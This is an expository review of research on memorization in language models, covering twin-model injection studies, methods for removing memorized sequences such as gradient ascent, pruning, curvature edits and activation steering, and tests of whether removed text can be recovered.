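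Injecting text at a late checkpoint leaves out most of pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead trained pairs of models from scratch, using 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data for one model in each pair, after removing any documents that already contained them. They randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies come from the same sources as the others, so they show what the model can do with similar material it has never seen.

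Several of the results bear on what exposure does:

- The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the models that trained on 500 billion tokens than in those that trained on 100 billion.
- When all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training, the final 1B model had not memorized them. When they all appeared in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that saw them throughout.
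- A single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks.
- For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model with the smaller corpus, four copies measurably raised the probability of the text, but exact extraction showed a difference only from 16 copies.

Training on a text can affect a model well before the model reproduces any of it, and a model can forget text that it was trained on many times. Finding a text in the corpus or failing to extract it from the model is therefore not enough to determine how training on it affected the model.

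Training twin models takes a lot of compute. The whole Hubble suite took about 200,000 A100 GPU-hours. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduce the compute per study by running ten experiments in one training run. They tested for interference between the experiments and found it negligible. Their software lets researchers run similar experiments from OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 checkpoints.

Making a twin for naturally memorized text would require retraining, so researchers need evidence that takes less compute to obtain. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) argues that extraction tests can misclassify common sequences as memorized, and proposes a check that needs no retraining. It uses the probability of the suffix without its particular prefix, since a high probability suggests generic text. A low probability is less conclusive because predictable text can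 have one too. For example, the rows of the integer table are improbable on their own and become easy to predict only after the prefix has established the pattern.

A comparison model trained on different data can help distinguish memorized text from predictable text. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL for this, as well as a model they trained on a separate part of the same web collection. If the comparison model also completes a sequence, the sequence may be a predictable pattern or a widely copied text such as the MIT licence. Either way, it is a poor test of whether unlearning has removed one document's influence.

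### Choosing sequences for an unlearning test

A sequence is a good test case for data removal if it meets these conditions:

- The model produces the suffix on the researcher's own equipment. *Don't Forget!* could not reproduce about 10–20% of the sequences it sampled from the published Pythia lists, probably because small numerical differences changed a token here and there.
- A model that never trained on the text gives the suffix a low probability. For injected text, the control twin can show this. For natural text, an earlier checkpoint or a model with different training data gives weaker evidence.
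- The prefix doesn't give the suffix away through a series or a template. Simple filters can miss this. The 16-distinct-token rule that Chang and colleagues used, for example, excludes a repeated word but not necessarily a list of consecutive numbers.
- The researcher knows roughly how many copies the corpus contains, including near-copies, and puts all of them in the forget set.
- Similar passages, memorized about as strongly, are available as a retain set. Wei and colleagues split their 256-copy texts in half for this purpose, and asked three unlearning methods to remove one half and keep the other. All three methods also damaged the half that they should have kept.

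Injected passages satisfy these conditions most easily. But passages that researchers add after pretraining are the last thing the model learns, and the Hubble results show that text seen late in training is easier to extract than text spread through the whole run. A method that removes freshly injected passages therefore still needs to be tested on text the model learned during pretraining.

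## How memorized sequences are removed

The most direct way to stop a model from reproducing a passage is to train it to increase its loss on that passage. Other methods delete neurons or individual weights, remove components of weight matrices, or leave the parameters unchanged and adjust the model's internal state while it generates text. All these methods also tend to raise perplexity on ordinary text.

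### Gradient ascent

Training works by lowering a quantity called the loss. For a passage x, the loss is

L(x) = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A training step calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Gradient ascent moves them with the gradient instead, for the passages in the forget set:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of L(forget set)

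Jang and colleagues applied this to language models in 2022, using only the forget set, as Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) describe in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*.

The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent never stops by itself. Its effect on a memorized token also grows as the token's probability falls. The gradient on the correct token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability p, is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for a firmly memorized token with p = 0.99 and 0.9 once p has fallen to 0.1. A run that goes on too long can therefore do a lot of damage to the model.

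Jang and colleagues stop gradient ascent when the model predicts the forget set no better, on average, than text it has never seen. They score each passage by the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly from the true preceding text. GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, predict between 29.94% and 34.02% of tokens correctly in unseen text, depending on their size. The rule roughly matches the goal of data removal, because a model retrained without the forget set would not have seen it either, although that model would still score above average on a template.

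Another way to limit the damage is to add a retain term. The model then trains to minimize

−L(forget set) + c × L(retain set)

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, and the second rises if it gets worse at the retain set. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. With Pythia or OLMo, researchers can take the retain set from the model's own training data, whereas for a closed model they would need a substitute. The second term protects only the kind of text in the retain set. If that set is a random sample of web pages, little in the objective stops the model from losing other memorized passages.

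### Adjusting the treatment to each passage

A stopping rule based on an average can miss passages that are still memorized. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou ran gradient ascent on GPT-Neo 1.3B with 32 passages of 200 tokens each, until the average share of tokens predicted correctly fell to the 33% threshold. The model then predicted more than 60% of the tokens correctly in five passages, and fewer than 10% in eight others. The 1 − p effect may be part of the reason. The gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability, so weakly memorized passages get large gradients from the start.

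Some researchers count both very high and very low scores on a passage targeted for removal as failures. A high score suggests that the model still has the passage memorized. An unusually low score can reveal to someone inspecting the model that the passage was targeted, and it may also mean that the model has lost common phrases it needs elsewhere.

Their alternative, selective gradient ascent, works as follows:

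1. Score every passage in the forget set, and pick out those above a chosen limit.
2. Run gradient ascent on those passages only, for one pass.
3. Score the whole forget set again, and repeat until no passage exceeds the limit.
4. If the average is still above the level for unseen text, continue with the most strongly memorized passages until it isn't.

The rescoring matters because passages share phrases, so removing one can change another's score. For the same reason, treating the passages one at a time would make the result depend on their order.

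Bărbulescu and Triantafillou compared the two methods on forget sets of 16 passages, averaging over five sets. They counted the passages that ended up with a score below 15% or above 60%. They also used the F1 score, where higher is better, to measure how closely the model's replies matched the reference replies in four dialogue benchmarks.

| GPT-Neo model | Outliers: before | Gradient ascent | Selective ascent | F1: before | Gradient ascent | Selective ascent |
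|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 10.27 | 2.28 | 1.86 |
| 1.3B | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 12.86 | 11.34 | 12.63 |
| 2.7B | 16.0 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 11.23 | 10.99 | 10.94 |

Selective ascent has low counts partly by design, because it targets the same individual scores that are counted. The paper's term for the outliers, "extractable", is also too strong. A passage with 65% of its tokens predicted correctly may never be reproduced word for word, and one below 15% certainly won't be under greedy decoding. The evidence is stronger that ordinary gradient ascent can meet its target on average while leaving several passages largely intact. Neither version is usable on the smallest model, which lost about 80% of its dialogue score.

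Bărbulescu and Triantafillou also tested task arithmetic, which trains the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original parameters. On the 125M model, this kept a dialogue score of 7.18 and left only 2.2 outliers. They had expected it to work badly for memorized text, because a model that has already memorized a passage barely changes when trained on it again. On the 2.7B model, it left 1.6 outliers but had a lower dialogue score than either kind of gradient ascent. No method they tried was best at every model size.

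### Pruning neurons and weights

Gradient ascent can change every parameter in the model, whereas pruning identifies the parts that a memorized passage depends on and sets only those to zero. It usually targets neurons, units inside a layer that each combine the layer's inputs into a single number, the activation. Each neuron has thousands of weights, the parameters that determine how the inputs affect its activation and how the activation affects the layer's output, so removing one neuron deletes all of its weights.

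Sakarvadia and colleagues tested five methods of choosing which neurons to remove. They took these methods, along with their Pythia test sequences, from the study by Chang and colleagues. One method, Act, ranks neurons by their activations on the memorized text, without using gradients. Another, Slim, uses gradients to learn a score for each neuron. Both methods then remove the highest-ranked neurons. Most of the neuron methods removed about 4–6% of a model's neurons.

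A neuron can contribute to both memorized and ordinary text, so deleting individual weights allows more precise removal than deleting whole neurons. The Greedy method deletes one weight at a time. It runs the model on a mixture of memorized and ordinary passages, counting the loss on memorized passages as negative and the loss on ordinary ones as positive. It then deletes the weight with the largest gradient in absolute value and repeats the process. Deleting 0.001% of the weights this way took about two hours on Pythia 2.8B and ten hours on Pythia 6.9B. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore tested Greedy only at that setting, while they tuned the other methods, so Greedy might do better than their results suggest.

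Greedy's ranking is also crude because it ignores the gradient's sign. The size of the gradient shows how sensitive the loss is to a weight, but not whether deleting the weight would raise or lower the loss.

### BalancedSubnet

Sakarvadia and colleagues designed BalancedSubnet to learn which weights to delete by trying out deletions. It trains a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or deleted, and never changes the values of the weights it keeps. The procedure has four steps:

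1. Give every weight a random score.
2. In each layer, set the highest-scoring weights to zero and leave the rest at their original values.
3. Run this masked model on a mixed batch of memorized and ordinary passages, and calculate the objective below.
4. Adjust the scores to lower the objective, restore all the weights, and return to step 2.

objective = −(1 − α) × L(memorized text) + α × L(ordinary text)

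Minimizing the objective raises the loss on memorized text and keeps it low on ordinary text. The team tried values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for α, the weight on ordinary text. At 0.9, ordinary text counts nine times as much as memorized text.

Step 4 can't use the ordinary gradient, which is zero because a tiny change in a score usually doesn't alter which weights are deleted. BalancedSubnet instead uses a straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient as if the deletion varied smoothly with the score. After up to 20 passes through the data, it permanently deletes the highest-scoring weights.

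The table below gives the results for the finished Pythia models. "Memorized" is the share of the 505 test sequences that the model continued exactly, and perplexity is measured on 1,632 random sequences from the Pile. Subnet is BalancedSubnet without the term for ordinary text.

| Method | What it deletes | 2.8B: memorized | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: memorized | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
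| None | – | 53.47% | 21.98 | 89.31% | 19.46 |
| Slim | Neurons | 31.88% | 23.22 | 58.02% | 20.14 |
| Act | Neurons | 8.91% | 27.90 | 7.13% | 25.53 |
| Greedy | Weights | 4.36% | 32.35 | 1.39% | 34.57 |
| Subnet | Weights | 9.90% | 30.08 | 3.17% | 29.41 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 9.11% | 23.02 | 6.53% | 22.73 |

Greedy removed nearly all the recitation from the 6.9B model but raised perplexity by 78%. Slim raised perplexity by only 3%, but the model still recited more than half of the sequences. BalancedSubnet comes much closer to achieving both low recitation and low perplexity. On the 2.8B model, both were lower than with Slim, and memorization fell from 53.47% to 9.11% while perplexity rose by about 5%.

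BalancedSubnet differs from Subnet only in adding a retain term. On the 2.8B model, the two methods suppressed about the same amount of memorization, but perplexity was 30.08 with Subnet and 23.02 with BalancedSubnet. On the 6.9B model, the retain term again prevented most of the damage, but BalancedSubnet left twice as many sequences memorized as Subnet did.

Removing memorized sequences with BalancedSubnet still considerably raises the larger model's perplexity. The edited Pythia 6.9B has a perplexity of 22.73, which is worse than the 21.98 of the unedited 2.8B model, even though it has over twice as many parameters.

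The results also depend on how Sakarvadia and colleagues chose the settings for each method. They added the percentage change in memorization to the percentage change in perplexity and took the setting with the lowest total. A 10% rise in perplexity was therefore acceptable if it came with more than a 10% fall in memorization. A hospital that has to keep patient records from leaking might accept a larger rise in perplexity for the same fall, and a company mildly worried about copyright might accept only a smaller one.

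BalancedSubnet and Subnet deleted far more weights than the other weight methods, roughly 2–10% of those in the Pythia models compared with less than 0.01% for most of the others. In the 2.8B model, 2–10% is roughly 56 million to 280 million weights, deleted to suppress 505 short passages. Sakarvadia and colleagues describe the removal as precise. The low perplexity supports this insofar as it shows that most of the deleted weights did little for ordinary text, but it doesn't show that all of them stored the passages.

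Further training on ordinary text can also remove memorized sequences. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried this on language models of about 7 million parameters that had memorized some deliberately altered Wikipedia passages. Five more passes through the unaltered data eliminated the recitation and improved perplexity from 56.87 to 51.74, but took about an hour. BalancedSubnet took a minute and a half and left perplexity almost unchanged at 57.18. The researchers judged further training too slow and didn't test it on Pythia. It might well work there, since the Hubble models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it would take much more computation.

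### Removing directions with low curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) proposes an edit that, unlike BalancedSubnet, doesn't need examples of the text to remove. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move from their current values in a particular direction. Earlier research had found that the loss for a memorized example is sharply curved, because a small change to the right parameters is enough to stop the model from reciting it.

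Merullo and colleagues remove the directions whose curvature is low when averaged over many passages, expecting these to serve individual memorized passages, and keep the directions that many texts share. A direction can matter a great deal to one passage and still have low average curvature. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all thousand passages averages 1.

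Calculating the full curvature of a 7-billion-parameter model is impossible in practice, so they use an approximation called K-FAC. They run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and collect two matrices for each weight matrix they want to edit:

A = average of a aᵀ  
G = average of g gᵀ

Here a is the list of numbers entering the weight matrix, and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. The matrices A and G can each be broken down into directions, called eigenvectors, and eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the data lies along each direction. One eigenvector from A and one from G together define a component of the weight matrix. This component takes input along the first direction and produces output along the second. Its curvature mass is the product of the two eigenvalues.

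Suppose that G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. There are four components:

| | A: 3 | A: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **G: 4** | 12 | 4 |
| **G: 1** | 3 | 1 |

The four components have a total curvature mass of 20. The edit keeps components from largest to smallest until their combined mass reaches a chosen share of the total, then sets the rest to zero. With a 60% threshold, the kept mass must reach 12, so the edit keeps only the first component and removes the other three. With a 75% threshold, it must reach 15, so the edit keeps the first two. Because a few components hold most of the mass, a 60% threshold can remove well over 40% of the components.

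In OLMo 2 7B, Merullo and colleagues applied a 60% threshold to two weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. The calculation doesn't use memorized text, but they chose the layers and threshold by testing many combinations on known memorized passages. Anyone applying the edit to a new model would currently need some such passages for testing too, although they wouldn't have to list everything they wanted to suppress.

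### Testing the edit on text outside the forget set

Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet on two kinds of memorized text. The first was 1,000 passages from Dolma, each with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. They used half of the passages to train BalancedSubnet and choose settings for the curvature edit, then tested both methods on the other half. The second was 512 historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. They used the quotations only for testing. They chose settings that gave the edited models similar perplexities.

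| OLMo 2 7B | Dolma: exact recitation | Quotations: exact recitation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Surprisingly for a method that works from a list, BalancedSubnet almost entirely stopped the model from reciting Dolma passages that weren't on the list. Its objective doesn't prevent this, because the ordinary text it protects contains no memorized passages. This is a serious side effect for anyone who wants to remove one document and leave the rest alone. The unlearning methods tested on the Hubble models had the same problem.

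The famous quotations test whether suppression also affects memorized text of a different kind. The curvature edit removed most of them, while BalancedSubnet left 60% in place. A developer who wants the model to stop reciting anything at all would prefer the curvature edit, but a newsletter publisher who wants one issue removed has no reason to want the quotations removed too. The paper is inconsistent about which outcome is better, since an appendix describes the quotations as a check on whether each method preserves knowledge it didn't target, but the main results treat less recitation as better.

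The two columns are also hard to compare because less damage is enough to break a 48-token match than an 8-token one. If each token had an independent 94% chance of surviving an edit, about 5% of 48-token suffixes would survive intact, compared with 61% of 8-token suffixes. Those figures are close to BalancedSubnet's results on the two sets. Errors in generated text aren't independent, but suffix length could explain much of the gap between BalancedSubnet's two scores. Length can't explain why the curvature edit did so much better on the same quotations.

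BalancedSubnet left more exact copies on Dolma than the curvature edit did, but its outputs were further from the original text on average, with an edit distance of 86% of the suffix length compared with 70%. In the samples that Merullo and colleagues inspected, BalancedSubnet mostly produced nonsense when given the start of a memorized passage. Nonsense also has a large edit distance from the original text, so a large distance indicates a good edit only if the output is readable.

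The singular value edit in the last row of the table makes it less clear how much curvature matters. It splits a weight matrix into components without running the model on any text, then removes the components that contribute least to the matrix. On the 7B model, it did about as well as the curvature edit. Curvature seemed to help more on the 1B model, where 27.7% of the quotations remained after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular value edit, at nearly the same perplexity. Both edits rest on the assumption that rarely used components serve mainly to recite text, but the curvature edit also weakened the model's arithmetic and its recall of facts.

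### Steering the model as it generates

At every token, each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next layer. Activation steering changes the hidden state while the model is running, without changing the parameters. The simplest version applies the same correction at every token, including the many unrelated to memorized text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) instead applies a correction only when the hidden state suggests that the model is reciting memorized text.

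To find out what recitation looks like, they compare the finished model with a reference model that has seen less of the text, which for Pythia is an early checkpoint. For each token in a set of training passages they calculate

ω = log p(token, finished model) − log p(token, reference model)

In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", if both models give "is" a probability of 0.9, ω is 0 for that token. If the finished model also gives the first digit a probability of 0.9, but the reference model spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits and gives it 0.1, ω is about 2.2. As with any comparison against an early checkpoint, a high value doesn't prove memorization, so Zhang and colleagues use ω only to identify positions where memorization is likely.

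They then calculate two directions from the hidden states and gradients at high-ω and low-ω positions. The probe, u, detects likely recitation, and the steer, v, is the direction of the correction. On Pythia, the hidden state h at one layer becomes

h′ = h − β × max(0, u·h − ε) × v / (u·v)

with a small minimum value for u·v so that the division can't blow up. The product u·h is the probe's response, ε is a threshold, and β sets the strength. Suppose that ε is 3, β is 0.2 and u·v is 1. A response of 2.9 leaves the hidden state unchanged, while a response of 5 subtracts 0.4 times the steer. The reference model and the gradients are needed only for the preparation, so steering adds very little computation when the model is in use.

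Steering reduced exact recitation from 52.87% to 6.93% on Pythia 2.8B, and from 89.31% to 6.96% on Pythia 6.9B. Perplexity rose from 21.75 to 28.26 on the smaller model and from 19.46 to 29.15 on the larger one. Sakarvadia and colleagues report about the same suppression with much less damage for BalancedSubnet.

Zhang and colleagues report very different figures for BalancedSubnet from those in the earlier paper. In their comparison, it left 86.73% of the sequences memorized on the 6.9B model, and on the 2.8B model it reached 5.94% only at a perplexity of 31.52. Different settings could explain some of this, but there are other reasons for caution. On the 6.9B model, five of the seven pruning methods they list have a lower perplexity than the unedited model. It seems more likely that the perplexities were measured in different ways than that deleting parts of Pythia made it better at predicting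 ordinary text. They also give the same running time for BalancedSubnet on that model as the earlier paper, 233.42 seconds, although the other two figures differ. The OLMo 2 experiments, in which a third team used BalancedSubnet to suppress most recitation with a moderate loss of performance, fit the original results better. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that steering is the better method.

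In a separate experiment, steering also worked on most passages that weren't used to prepare it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the two directions from 70% of a pool of 505 memorized sequences and tested them on the other 30%, using the deduplicated Pythia 2.8B. At a high steering strength, the model still recited 9.65% of the held-out sequences exactly, and perplexity was 25.04, compared with 22.35 without steering. They also tried a stricter rule that starts the correction only when the probe's response exceeds the threshold at two tokens in a row. Perplexity fell to 24.15, but the model recited 11.18% of the sequences.

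Steering can only suppress memorized text in the output, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Anyone who has downloaded Pythia can run it without steering, and the model will still reproduce the passages.

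## Whether the removed text can still be recovered

After an edit, a tester usually repeats the original test with the same prefix, greedy decoding and a single output. If the suffix no longer appears, the edit may have broken only the link between that prompt and the passage, so that a slightly different prompt still produces it. The edit may instead have stopped the model from reciting the passage under any prompt the tester tries. Or the model may now be indistinguishable from one that never trained on the passage.

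| Claim about the edited model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It no longer completes the passage from one prompt | The output, or the probability of the suffix, after the original prefix |
| It no longer produces the passage from any tested prompt | The same measurements for many prompts, including prefixes that start and stop elsewhere and reworded prefixes |
| It keeps no measurable trace of the passage | A comparison model that never trained on the passage, and matching results for both models on prompts, probabilities, hidden states and relearning |

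The second claim covers only what the tester tried. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines extraction relative to a particular prefix and decoding scheme, so a passage that greedy decoding does not produce may still appear under sampling. The third claim needs a comparison model because a model that was never trained on a passage may still complete part of it. The paired Hubble models from Wei and colleagues allow this comparison for inserted text, but text that Pythia or OLMo memorized in pretraining usually has no matching model trained without it.

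### Shifted and reworded prompts

Huang and colleagues had reason to expect that one prompt would not be enough to test whether the text could still be recovered. They gave the unedited Pythia 6.9B altered versions of the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel. The model still ended it with "perfectly normal, thank you very much" when the Dursleys lived at number ten or in Oak Street, or were renamed Mr and Mrs Slytherin. It wrote something else when they were renamed the Kingsleys, or when "proud to say" became "glad to say". Similar prompts often trigger the same memorized text, but a tester can't easily predict which ones will.

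They then tested three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M, a small model that, like Pythia, was trained on the Pile. Each passage had a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation that the model had memorized. The methods were gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning (which changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients) and neuron pruning, which removed 0.1% of the neurons. For each passage, the team made about 1,000 variants of the prompt, of two types:

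- Shifted prompts start or stop in a different place. Some drop tokens from the beginning, and others run on into the continuation by up to 20 tokens.
- Reworded prompts replace one word, or one run of digits or characters, with something similar. ChatGPT suggested about ten substitutes for each word.

The score is the number of continuation tokens that the model reproduced exactly. For the variants, the team kept the best score across all prompts of each type. The table gives means and standard deviations.

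| Method | Original prompt | Best shifted prompt | Best reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 ± 18 | 35 ± 15 | 31 ± 21 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 ± 20 | 36 ± 16 | 34 ± 21 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 ± 4 | 14 ± 8 | 11 ± 10 |

After gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the model reproduced 22% of the passages in full from the original prompt and 56% from variants of it. Some of the failures were therefore due to weak edits, which a test using only the original prompt would have caught. Neuron pruning was more robust, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text on the variants, so its low scores partly reflect damage to the model.

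In one published example, an edit failed to fully remove a notice from California court opinions that mentions "rule 8.1115(b)". After gradient ascent, the model reproduced the notice up to "rule 8." and then diverged from it. When the prompt included the text through "rule 8.11", the model completed the rest correctly. The edit had disrupted the text at one point and left what followed intact, much as in the earlier calculation, where an edit lowers the probability of a single token. In another example, removing the first five characters of the prompt made the model produce a long hexadecimal string again.

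Output suppression has failed if a user can paste in a little more of the notice and get the rest. But *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the usual minimum for claiming extraction. A prompt that includes 20 tokens of a 50-token answer leaves at most 30 to reproduce. Scores from lengthened prompts should therefore be reported separately from scores for prompts that include none of the answer.

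### What an unexposed model would score

The original score comes from one attempt, while the other two are the best of many. They would be higher even if the variants were no more effective than the original prompt. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a model predicts each token of an unfamiliar text correctly with probability q. It matches at least m tokens in a row with probability qᵐ, and over n independent attempts the expected longest match is

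Σ [1 − (1 − qᵐ)ⁿ], summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

| Attempts | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 tokens | 1.0 tokens |
| 50 | 3.2 tokens | 6.0 tokens |
| 1,000 | 5.7 tokens | 10.3 tokens |

The right value of q depends on how predictable the text is. By Huang and colleagues' formula, each passage has only about 50 shifted prompts, and most of the 1,000 variants are reworded. Reworded prompts share most of their words and have the same target continuation, so they are far from independent, and the true benefit of trying so many is probably smaller than it would be if they were. For ordinary prose, taking the maximum can't explain matches of 31 to 36 tokens, even if q is 0.5. It could explain a larger part of the 11 tokens left after neuron pruning.

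But memorized passages are often not ordinary prose. Bordt and Pawelczyk's OLMo 2 model completed most of its test sequences without having seen them verbatim, though another model could already complete those sequences. By contrast, *FictionalQA* (2025) reports almost no exact completions when models had to supply the last 50 tokens of newly written fictional documents they had not trained on. A model not trained on the GPT-Neo passages could score anywhere between these results, depending on how many of the passages are templates or widely copied texts.

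The printed examples suggest that quite a few of the memorized texts appear in many documents. They include a notice that appears on many court opinions, a Shakespeare sonnet, and a hexadecimal string that the Ethereum blockchain repeats in most of its blocks. A model retrained without one of the documents containing such a text would very probably still recite it. The stress tests are therefore good evidence that the edits failed to suppress text, and weaker evidence that they failed to remove the influence of particular documents.

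Running the same prompts on a model that had never seen the passages would show how much of the score comes from memorization. Huang and colleagues built such models for their injection experiments, but their unlearning test used naturally memorized text, for which they had no control model. Cooper asks for the same kind of negative control in extraction research generally.

### Shifted prompts on OLMo 2

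Merullo and colleagues repeated the shifted-prompt test on OLMo 2, using their curvature edit, the singular value edit and BalancedSubnet. The continuations were 48 tokens long.

| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BalancedSubnet | 4.6 ± 10.5 | 9.8 ± 14.4 |
| Curvature edit | 6.6 ± 8.6 | 13.3 ± 9.3 |
| Singular value edit | 6.3 ± 8.9 | 12.8 ± 9.2 |

They compare these increases of five to seven tokens with the 16 and 13 tokens that Huang and colleagues found for gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, and conclude that the newer edits are much less sensitive to position. This is true in absolute terms, but the matched length still roughly doubled for all three newer edits. The comparison omits neuron pruning, which started from a similarly low score and rose by ten tokens. BalancedSubnet's increase was smaller than neuron pruning's, but the difference is less than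 the comparison suggests. The models also differ greatly in size, and the OLMo 2 test had no reworded prompts.

The remaining matches are hard to interpret without comparison to a model that wasn't trained on the text. If OLMo 2 predicts about half the tokens of unfamiliar text, 50 attempts would produce a match of about six tokens without any memorization, and an average of 9.8 is not far above that. But BalancedSubnet's standard deviation is larger than its mean, which suggests that the model reproduced very little of most passages and long stretches of a few. The share of passages reproduced in full would be more informative than the average. Even so, these results are evidence that an edit can block more than the exact prompt it was trained on.

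### Looking for traces inside the model

A model might stop producing a passage and still process it differently from unfamiliar text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for such differences with a linear probe, a classifier that adds up the numbers in a hidden state with learned weights. They trained it to separate memorized texts from paraphrases in a similar style. For example, they paired the start of the MIT licence, "Permission is hereby granted", with "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions".

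A probe can separate one such pair just by learning the words. Rupa and Andy therefore trained the probe on all pairs but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every pair. They then subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained to separate two sets of unmemorized paraphrases. Averaged over layers, the difference was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B. With a fixed pool of seven texts, it stayed between 0.27 and 0.33 for Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

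The probe detects something that memorized texts have in common. The auditor can't use it to recover the removed words, because they have to feed the passage into the model to get a reading.

Rupa and Andy then applied four published unlearning methods to Pythia-70M. Gradient ascent severely damaged the model, raising perplexity from 191 to over 10,000, yet the probe's accuracy at the last layer stayed at 0.929. Accuracy was the same after two of the other methods and fell to 0.857 after the fourth, which had barely suppressed the text.

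These figures come from only seven pairs, so 0.929 is equivalent to 13 correct answers out of 14, and 0.857 to 12. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best accuracy from five layers, about one shuffle in twenty also reached 0.929. Chance is less likely to produce that value at a single layer chosen in advance, but seven pairs are too few to detect a partial loss of the signal. An untrained Pythia-70M with random parameters also showed an average difference of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model, so much of the effect may come from surface differences between the texts and their paraphrases. However, the difference disappeared by the last layer only in the untrained model.

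A toy experiment by Rupa and Andy includes a comparison missing from the Pythia experiment, a model that never memorized the text. They trained one model of about 810,000 parameters to memorize nine short secrets, and a second on the same prompts with constantly changing endings, so that it had nothing fixed to memorize. They then trained the first model to imitate the second. The first model's probability of producing a secret fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003, but the probe still reached an accuracy of 0.92 on it, compared with at most 0.66 on the second model. The first model's hidden states therefore still differed from those of a model that never memorized the secrets, even though its output had become similar. It is unknown whether this also happens in a model of practical size.

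### What erasing the probe's signal achieves

A surviving signal doesn't show that the passage can be recovered. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from Pythia-70M's hidden states at one layer, the difference at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the memorized texts, and their log-probability fell by at most 0.116 per token. The signal is therefore largely separate from whatever produces the recitation. Finding the signal after an edit is evidence against a claim that no measurable trace remains, but not against a claim that no tested prompt recovers the passage.

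The paper's method, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model to erase this signal. At each chosen layer, it pushes a memorized text and its paraphrase towards the same value along the probe's direction. Another term in the objective preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text. On Pythia-70M, this made each memorized token about 26 times less probable on average and raised perplexity from 191 to 216.

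A new probe, trained after the edit, then classified every held-out text wrongly. The edit had reversed the signal without removing it, since anyone can flip the answers of a classifier that is always wrong and get one that is always right. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting whichever is higher, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, so that auditors don't mistake an accuracy of zero for a missing signal. A second version of the method, which is designed to defeat linear probes, covers all token positions. It reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 0.55 in the middle layers, but more flexible classifiers still reached up to 0.79 there, and accuracy at the last layer was 0.93.

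### Natural text and injected text

Rupa and Andy also tested whether a probe for text memorized in pretraining detects injected text. They trained Pythia-70M on a new string until the model gave it a very high probability, then applied a probe fitted to the naturally memorized texts. Its accuracy on the injected string was 0.521 at one depth and 0.500, no better than guessing, at all others. When they injected five strings and tested for a signal common to them, accuracy reached only 0.514, while a probe separated matched decoys, none of them memorized, with an accuracy of up to 0.683.

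The natural texts were mostly licences and other boilerplate, which appeared many times over a long training run. The injected strings differed in content and in how and when the model learned them, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. It also covers only a 70-million-parameter model. Still, the result is another reason to test unlearning methods on natural passages as well as injected ones.

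The probe failed to detect the injected string even though the model had certainly memorized it. Chance-level probe accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a passage has left no trace.

### Whether further training brings the text back

If an edited model starts reciting a passage again after brief training on other text, its parameters must have kept some of the passage. Reciting it after training on the passage itself is much weaker evidence, because a model that had never seen the passage would learn it too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) therefore requires that the new training data contain none of the target text, and uses a retrained model as the standard. Ideally, the retrained model should not produce the target after the same further training.

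When Rupa and Andy trained their edited toy model on the secret itself, the secret returned within one to three steps after every edit they tried, which they take as evidence that the edits had not removed it. But the unedited model, which already knew the secret, took two steps by the same count, and they give no figure for a model that had never learned it. When they instead trained the edited model for 50 steps on background text without the secret, the secret stayed suppressed, with a probability below 0.0026.

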